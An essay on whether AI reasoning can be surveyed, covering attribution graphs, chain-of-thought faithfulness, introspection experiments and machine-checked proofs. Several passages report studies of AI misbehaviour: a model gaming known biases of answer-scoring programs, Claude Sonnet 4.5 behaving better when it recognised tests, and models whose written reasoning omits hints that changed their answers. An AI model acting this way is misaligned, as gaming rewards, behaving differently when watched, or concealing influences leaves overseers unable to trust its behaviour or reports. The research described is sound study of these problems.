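In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for studying how a language model reaches a particular answer and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study a range of answers. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

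Because of superposition, the original model's units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first build a replacement model. They train 30 million new units, called features, to stand in for the layers of ordinary units, with a penalty for having many active at once. On average, about 235 features are active for each word or piece of a word. Many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas, but the replacement is far from perfect. For a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on only half of the prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones.

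To study one prompt, the researchers then add error terms that correct the substitute's mistakes but have no interpretation. They also keep the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on each earlier word. These changes guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The next step is the tracing. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. A source s contributes to a target t the amount

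$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.6 to a Texas feature. It contributes 1.2. If another feature contributes 0.1 and an error term 0.3, then Dallas accounts for three quarters of the total of 1.6.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A program removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain. The researchers label features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features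 for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to "Austin", so the model reaches the answer both through the state and without it.

This is still a hypothesis about the original model, based on a substitute. To test it, the researchers intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". In another study, they found that the model often activates a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with that word. They inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

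Psychologists cannot test a person's reasons this way, because someone who has read a job applicant's file cannot read it again as if for the first time. Researchers can run a network again on the same input with one influence removed, so they can sometimes find an influence that no reviewer would see in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cater to known biases in the programs that score chatbots' answers. For example, these programs favoured answers that advised calling the emergency services whenever the law came up. When asked for the top law schools, the model went on to give this advice in 42% of samples and urged the user to vote in 56%. When the researchers suppressed the features related to these biases, the rates fell to 6% and 0%. This kind of experiment might establish whether an applicant's neighbourhood influenced a network's decision on a loan,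 which a colleague reviewing a loan officer's file usually cannot do for the officer's decision.

### What the graphs leave out

The Anthropic team found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not choose the prompts at random, and they judged for themselves which graphs were satisfying. Even in the successful cases, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

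One gap is attention. The graphs show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. When asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the model picks option B. The graph traces this mainly to a feature for words that follow "(b)" and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that respond to the correct option. A later post on Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, extends the method to attention but mentions many open questions.

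Error terms can hide even more. When somebody asked for malicious software in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, the model declines questions unless features for a familiar name suppress the features for "can't answer". An explanation of why it made up an answer therefore has to include why the "can't answer" features were off.

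The labels can also be wrong. Two-digit addition is unusually easy to study because there are only 10,000 such sums, so the researchers could check what each feature did on all of them. They found that the model estimates the total roughly and calculates the last digit exactly, in parallel, which differs from the method it gives when asked. They also found many mistakes in the labels they had given these features based on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for totals that end in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features with vaguer subjects, such as the many involved in refusing requests.

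Finally, the substitute may reach the right answer by a different route from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a broad claim, such as that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, than for the exact strength of a connection. A group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) has replicated and extended the method, so people outside the original team can now apply it and look for flaws.

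### Giving up on the whole network

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he had once hoped researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but no longer expected it. In December 2025 his team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped pursuing that goal.

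The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It had spent much of 2024 on methods that, like Anthropic's substitute, break a network's activity into features, and saw no sign that the methods' errors would go away. Sparse networks seemed unlikely to become efficient enough to be practical. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Many important behaviours now also involve long written reasoning and repeated use of outside tools, so explaining a single next word covers much less of what a model does.

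The team thinks that researchers can achieve a good deal with partial understanding. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in some existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts and found a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found a consideration that affected the model's answers, though they knew little about how it did so.

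Others still aim for complete understanding. Some, including Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse networks, argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden fault. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who find no circuit for deception in a replacement model can't conclude that the original has none.

The DeepMind team's decision is weak evidence for essential opacity. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years and thought other projects would do more good, and it says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment. But the obstacles it describes are more informative than the worst-case results about circuits, because they arose in work on real networks.

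### Learning a concept from a network

People can sometimes learn a concept from a network without being able to explain the rest of the network. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched its network for concepts that chess players did not already have. The paper treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and kept only concepts that were absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

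Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four improved. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and practice may explain some of it. A comparison group that gets no instruction, as in the chick-sexing study, would help check for this. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than a definition, so they might find it hard to say what they had learned. But the result is some evidence that expert players can learn concepts from a superhuman program.

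The other case comes from eye medicine. Doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease, and they did not know that these photographs also reveal a patient's sex. In 2021 *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reported a network that had learned to identify sex from 84,743 photographs. It was right 86.5% of the time on other photographs from the same collection and 78.6% of the time on 252 from a specialist eye centre. In the specialist centre's photographs, it was right for 69.4% of eyes in which disease affected the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision, and 85.4% of healthy eyes. This suggested that the network relied partly on the fovea, but did not show which features it used.

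In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to turn such a network's performance into something doctors could use. They trained their own network and studied images that highlighted which parts of a photograph had influenced it. From these they listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again in another. For example, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve. Before learning about these differences, 26 eye specialists did no better than chance at telling the patient's sex, but afterwards they did much better.

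*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan et al., 2025) used networks to examine whether an eye disease caused by diabetes looks different in men and women. The study used 2,967 photographs and matched the two groups for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and other factors. Without this matching, a network could pick out the men by their age if, say, they were older.

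The five differences are good reasons for judging that an eye is male, whether or not the network relies on them. Researchers could test whether it does by changing the vessels in a photograph and seeing if the network's answer changes. They could also check whether the specialists now tend to misjudge the same photographs as the network, the comparison that made the chick-sexing study persuasive.

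### Explanations written by another AI

One person who spent a minute reading examples for each of 30 million features would need nearly 280 working years. Researchers therefore have language models write many of the feature labels, and the DeepMind team says that AI agents can now carry out some investigations of networks on their own. Ameisen and colleagues remark that features may one day need to make sense only to an AI.

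Whether such an explanation counts as a human survey depends on what a person can do with it. Suppose a program attributes the X-ray network's score to a metal marker in the corner of the image. A radiologist can judge at once that this is a bad reason for the score. A researcher can cover the marker, run the network again and see whether the score falls. By doing so, they survey that part of the network's reasoning, just as they would if a colleague had proposed the explanation.

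Some researchers train a language model to turn another network's internal activity into sentences. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that these sentences can describe reasoning the network never did, and that nobody can trace them back to particular parts of the activity. If readers can't check the sentences against the network, they can judge whether the reasons are good but have to trust the program that these are the network's reasons. They are then relying on testimony, and the opacity has moved from the network to the program that explains it.

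Checking a sample gives people some grounds for this trust. If somebody checks 300 labels at random and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. But with 30 million labels, nearly 300,000 could still be wrong, and a reader would not know which ones. Sampling therefore gives evidence that the program that wrote the labels is reliable, but it doesn't let a person survey the whole network. Reasoning that only another AI could ever follow would still be essentially opaque, because the definition is about human beings.

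### Networks, decisions and concepts

Nobody has fully surveyed a large language model. This could be because such models are essentially opaque, or only because the work is very expensive and the methods are a few years old. The modular addition study shows that a network with far too many parameters for a person to take in can still follow a short rule. It doesn't show that there is a short rule for everything a language model does, and Gao and colleagues take seriously the possibility that there isn't. No peer has fully surveyed a radiologist either. That would require knowing how the radiologist would read every possible film, and why.

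A peer reviews an expert's particular judgements, so the fairer comparison is with a network's individual answers. The Dallas example shows that people can sometimes recover some of the reasoning behind a large model's answer. But a second radiologist can assess the reasons for most ordinary readings in minutes, while specialists with full access to the model and purpose-built tools got a satisfying but incomplete picture for only about a quarter of prompts. It is unclear whether people could recover the reasons behind the other answers with different tools.

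A result from July 2026 may make the task easier. Anthropic reported, in a summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that its Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. If most of what counts as a reason is in that small set, people might be able to examine it and ignore the rest, much as colleagues ignore a radiologist's nerve cells. But a bias could also operate in the automatic processing.

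The case against essential opacity is strongest for single concepts. Eye specialists learned to see a patient's sex in a retina, though they previously could not and had no reason to think that anyone could. However, both studies could succeed only with concepts that suited people. Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that another network could not learn from examples, and Delavari's team could test only differences that someone had noticed and described. A concept that no human could learn would probably have dropped out before any grandmaster or eye specialist saw it, so these successes do not show how many such concepts exist.

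## Can a language model be questioned about its reasons as an expert can?

A radiologist who doubts a colleague's report usually starts by asking what made the shadow look malignant and whether a smooth edge would have changed the diagnosis. Language models also answer such questions about their output. Their answers could help the questioner by giving good reasons for the output or by revealing what produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output.

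Users can ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next piece. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, as notes help a person with a long calculation. An explanation written afterwards is too late to affect the answer. But even a chain of thought may leave out things that influenced the answer, since most of the network's computation never appears in the text.

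### Explaining a sum

In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The attribution graph instead showed the two parallel calculations described earlier. One gave a total of about 92 and the other a last digit of 5, which together gave 95.

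The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them as training adjusted its parameters until its answers were correct. Its explanation therefore need not match the method it uses.

The explanation is still a good reason to believe the answer, because anyone can check the steps and see that 95 is right. It is less useful for predicting the model's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a model that combines a poor estimate with the right last digit could get 85 or 105.

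In another of the study's examples, the written steps also failed to give the model's reasons. The researchers set a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, which the model could not work out directly, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but according to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the steps led to those instead. When the problem required a square root that the model could calculate, it got the right answer whatever they suggested.

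### Planting a hint

It would be impractical to draw and interpret a graph for every answer, so most tests of faithfulness use only the text. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. The faithfulness rate is

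$$\frac{\text{answers that changed to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint}}{\text{all answers that changed to the hinted option}}$$

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable parameters. Of the 10,276 answers that changed to match a written hint, 69.7% came with reasoning that acknowledged it. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

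DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the developer may have updated the model, and that the new study counted more kinds of text as an acknowledgement. A rate from one of these tests is therefore not a fixed property of a model. It also depends heavily on the hint:

| What the hint said about the wrong option | Changed answers that acknowledged the hint |
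|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The acknowledgement rate for the professor hint depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. It was 97.3% under a method that relied mainly on keywords, but 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Apparently the reasoning often mentioned the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the choice. Some answers may also have changed for other reasons, since a model that is about equally likely to answer B or C could switch after any small change to the question.

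A more basic objection is that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. No radiologist lists everything that contributed to a diagnosis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) supports this view with experiments in which small models answered the same question many times. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 attempts was faithful in nearly 90% of cases for one model and under 50% for the others. But a model that mentions a hint in 13% of its attempts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Someone who reads a single chain of thought would usually learn nothing about the hint. When the hint changed the answer, leaving it out is more like a loan officer not mentioning the applicant's neighbourhood than a radiologist not mentioning a minor sign.

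A peer who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who can also read the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers influenced by hints. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer shown to the user, and in only 11.8%, the hint appeared in neither. This doesn't show that the models would have denied the influence if someone had asked. Young, for example, prompted the models to select an answer, not to explain what had affected it.

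In ordinary use, influences often reach a model less directly. For example, an AI assistant might pick up a user's political opinions while searching their emails. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 15 models on 5,000 prompts that contained cues about a person's preferences. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

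All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Answers that matched the preference with no recorded decision made up a larger share of all answers when the cue came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this last gap. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue, but some matches could still be coincidences, with no decision to record.

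Companies that want to use a model cannot simply look up how faithful its explanations are. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI report some.

These models seem to do better than the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, none of whom mentioned the position of the stockings, but the comparison is unfair because nobody had told the shoppers in writing that position might matter. A model that mentions a hint may only be reading the question and guessing that the hint had an effect, as an onlooker could.

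### Detecting a planted concept

Researchers can test whether a model has access to something that an onlooker lacks by changing its internal activity without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activity in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern of numbers that represented dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the dust pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to identify the injected thought correctly. It also had to report the thought before the word "dust" appeared in its reply, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

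With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions where the right answer was no. When Lindsey injected concepts and simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected them.

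In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, using 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%, and neither model reported one when there was none. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

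Some of the detection may just be a tendency to answer yes to strange questions. With one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. But at the layers where the researchers found the best evidence of introspection, it reported injected thoughts more often than any of the imaginary experiences they asked about.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task easier to score. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked three smaller models to identify the position. The models averaged 44%, 54% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. However, the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well in earlier trials, and the weakest model reported a change in 37% of the runs that had none. The models scored below chance on random patterns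 of the same strength, so they were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. The researchers also traced the reports to particular attention heads. When they made these heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead.

A model's reports about itself also depend on how developers trained it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) presents evidence that models cannot tell injected trials from ordinary ones after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. They gain this ability later, when they learn from pairs of better and worse answers. A model also detected more injections after researchers removed its trained tendency to refuse requests. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise reports internal signs of detection that do not appear in the model's answer. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that there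 was nothing to report.

Some evidence meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard that a self-report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess. As Lederman and Mahowald recount, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But an expert's colleagues want to know why the expert chose a diagnosis, and explaining a choice is much harder than predicting one or noticing a planted concept. The experiments show that some self-reports depend on internal states, but they do not show that a model can generally identify the reasons for its answers.

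### Reasons as commitments

Some philosophers conclude that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI, since people also misreport their reasons. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that they overlook what happens after someone gives a reason. Suppose a recruiter turns down an applicant and says that the applicant lacked experience. Something else may have caused the decision, but the recruiter has now made a commitment. If she accepts someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she is likely to give experience more weight in future. Her explanation then becomes a better guide to her later decisions, even if it was wrong about the first one.

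Peters supports this with experiments on "choice blindness". Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. When they chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own political opinions in a similar way. People's opinions shifted, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for their changed opinions.

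These experiments show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but not that a stated reason governs their decisions about other cases, such as the next applicant. Peters supports that claim indirectly, by arguing that people would constantly accuse one another of inconsistency if their stated reasons were usually wrong, and that they rarely do. But the accusations may be rare because people can seldom compare enough decisions. A loan officer's colleagues would have to go through many files to notice that applicants with the same debts got different answers.

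The AI systems that Peters had in mind use one program to make a decision and another to estimate what influenced it. For example, a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend might rely on ethnicity, while the second program identifies age as the influence because the two are correlated in the records. This explanation doesn't make the first program rely on age, so it stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A person who gave age as the reason, however, might then start to rely on age.

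In a language model, the same network produces both the decision and the explanation, and the explanation becomes part of the input for the rest of the conversation. A stated reason can therefore affect later answers. Young's results are limited evidence of this. When the question included an invented statement that the model had previously chosen a particular wrong option, the 12 models switched to that option in 650 of 5,976 runs (about 11%). This looks like a weak version of choice blindness, although the statement was about an earlier answer rather than an earlier reason.

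One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model replied that it had meant to write it. Unlike most of the people in the photograph study, the model could detect the change, apparently by using its earlier internal activity.

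Any commitment the model makes normally ends with the conversation. Using a model doesn't change its parameters, so the next conversation starts without the stated reason unless someone saves it and supplies it again. The recruiter, by contrast, remembers what she said and has a reputation to protect. An organisation could partly make up for this difference by recording the model's stated reasons and checking its later decisions against them. It could also test the model on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in experience, which a recruiter would not agree to. The model would still not be regulating itself, because people would be holding it to its reasons.

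Even if a model isn't committed to the reasons it gives, its explanation may help people predict what it will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a related question. The paper argues that the explanations improve these predictions. If so, they are more than plausible stories, but this isn't evidence that giving an explanation binds the model to it, since an explanation that was already accurate would also help. To test for a binding effect, researchers would need to compare the later decisions of models that had stated a reason with those of models that had not.

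Peters also argues that an expert's intuitions often began as reasons that teachers and colleagues had examined, even if the expert has since forgotten those reasons, whereas a network finds its own correlations in data. This contrast is weaker for language models, because they learn partly from textbooks and experts' explanations. However, the example of adding 36 and 59 shows that a model can learn to repeat an explanation of one method while using another.

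### When a willing explainer fails

Even an explainer who knows the right reasons and wants to share them can fail. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) show this with a mathematical model that treats explanation as a search. The listener already knows some of the explainer's other concepts, but neither of them knows which. The explainer tries one concept at a time until they reach one that the listener knows, then uses it as a bridge to the new idea. In one example, an engineer has to explain to a doctor a program that combines many decision trees. The doctor is used to seeking second opinions, which would make a good bridge, but the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

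If every concept connects to every other, the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{N}{K+1}$$

If the explainer knows 1,000 concepts and shares nine with the listener, the average is 100 attempts. With 99 shared concepts it is ten, which helps explain why questions work so well between peers. If the explainer knows 10,000 concepts and still shares only nine with the listener, the average rises to 1,000. Greater expertise therefore makes explanation slower unless shared knowledge grows too.

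Each attempt also takes time and effort, and each failure is evidence that the two have little in common. Suppose at the start they consider every possible value of K equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success, the second 1 in 3, and the tenth 1 in 11. If an explanation is worth the effort of ten attempts, it makes sense to give up after nine failures. With 1,000 concepts, nine of them shared, they would give up without finding a shared one about 92% of the time. People who are confident that they share some knowledge have reason to keep trying for longer.

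The model makes explanation too hard by assuming that the explainer searches blindly, when a good teacher has some idea of what a student knows and the student's questions narrow the search. In other ways it makes explanation too easy, because the listener accepts any chain of connections, however long, and the explainer can put every concept into words. Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to trust some AI systems without an explanation. The same argument applies to a radiologist with ten minutes to explain a scan. This kind of failure is individual opacity, since a listener with more time or more shared concepts could succeed. It would be essential opacity only if no human could ever acquire a bridging concept.

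The model also depends on the explainer honestly reporting the connections that support the conclusion, which is the assumption most in doubt when the explainer is a language model. Truong and colleagues warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who accept these may ask for fewer explanations later. A doctor will stop asking questions as readily after accepting a spurious explanation as after understanding a real one.

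## Can a result be trusted when no one can survey how it was reached?

People who cannot find out how a network reached a result can still check the result itself or the source's track record. Somebody who hears that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can multiply the two numbers, however they were found. Most of us rely on track records when we judge weather forecasts. Mathematics offers the clearest cases of checking a result, and medicine depends heavily on track records.

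### A proof too long to read

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a list of cases that a computer then checked. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, report that there were 1,834 cases and that the computer took more than a month. Nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

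Tymoczko, who denied that this proof was surveyable, argued in 1979 that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem in the way that physicists know the result of an experiment. His reason was that belief in the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true answers, and only experience can support this premise. This contradicted the view, which philosophers had mostly held, that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on observation or experiment.

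Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and their brilliant colleague Simon, who proves many theorems in the normal way. Later Simon starts to skip steps, reporting that he has verified them himself and that the proof is too long to write out. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer plays the same part in an argument. If we find it bizarre to rely on Simon but acceptable to rely on a computer, the only possible reason is that we have strong evidence that the computer is reliable and none that Simon is.

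Tyler Burge rejected this account in 1998, and Duede and Davey side with him. Burge compares the computer to memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician relies on her memory of having proved a minor result that morning. Her memory could be wrong, but she doesn't add "my memory is usually reliable" to her premises, and nobody calls her theorem an experimental finding. On Burge's view, she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has some reason to doubt it. Appel and Haken could rely on the computer in the same way, because it did the checks they would have done, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was checking and what it was doing with it. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. Engineers had to test the machine first, but on this view the tests only establish that it can carry out the reasoning, and the theorem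 rests on the reasoning.

Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has nearly always been right, other people have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but they don't have the kind of warrant that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey go further and deny that these people have mathematical knowledge.

Whether a computer is enough like memory for Burge's argument to work is debatable. Nobody can reason without memory, whereas mathematicians choose to use a computer and would be foolish to trust one that had never passed a test. But the choice between Burge and Tymoczko matters for opaque AI whatever one thinks of the term "a priori". If Tymoczko is right, a good enough record could put Simon on a par with the computer, whereas Burge's view implies that no record could, because the Martians would still not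 know what Simon was doing.

### Checking what an opaque source produces

Duede and Davey imagine Appel and Haken using a trained network. Mathematicians can represent each case as a graph, a set of dots with lines between some of them, where joined dots must get different colours. Suppose Appel and Haken train the network on many graphs known to be colourable with four colours and many known not to be, and it never makes a mistake on new ones. They then give it the 1,834 cases, and it classifies every one as colourable with four. As with Burge's genius, nobody knows what procedure the network follows, so its classifications give only inductive support to the theorem.

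If the network reported that one case could not be coloured, however, mathematicians could examine that case themselves. If it were a real exception, they would know the theorem was false, whatever they thought of the network. It would also help if the network produced a colouring for each case, because anyone can check a colouring by looking at each line in turn.

A real example involves cap sets. These are sets of points, each given by a list of n numbers that can be 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In 2023 researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that search for large cap sets. For n = 8, one program found a set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. For any two points there is exactly one third point that would break the rule, so checking the set means looking at

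$$\frac{512 \times 511}{2} = 130{,}816$$

pairs and confirming that the third point is missing each time. This is tedious but simple, and it requires no knowledge of how the language model works.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to check in this way. Duede and Davey propose having the opaque system write its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by a stated rule. For example, the rule modus ponens allows the step "n² is even" to follow from "if n is even, then n² is even" and "n is even". A separate program then checks that each step obeys the rules. This proof-checker can be mathematically transparent even though the system that wrote the proof is not, since it does what a patient human checker would do. Duede and Davey conclude that people who run the checker and get no errors know the theorem a priori, even if no human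 could ever follow how the system found the proof or read the proof through. In Tymoczko's story, this would be like having Simon write out every step and a clerk check the pages against a rulebook.

The argument that the source's opacity is harmless holds only if the checker works and the formal statement means what people think it means. Several AI results from 2026 show how much is needed to meet both conditions in practice.

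### Three results from 2026

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, discusses a problem about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then some other polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has the determinant

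$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1,$$

and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes his casual announcement on social media. Such a map is easy to check. One computes nine derivatives and a determinant, then rules out an inverse by finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof assistant Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement. Explaining why this map works is harder. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen's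 *Jacobian Conjecture* shows that some simple properties account for which terms appear in it, but leaves their coefficients unexplained.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers cannot get by with vastly fewer look-ups than ordinary computers on most inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an unreleased Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had passed a check in Lean and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Four computer scientists had already written an explanation for others. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, remarks that he is no longer an expert on it. He was in the position of Hardwig's layperson, except that he could rely on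 a proof-checker as well as peers.

No such peers were available for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had produced with an internal Anthropic model. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at ten pages a day would take 68 years.

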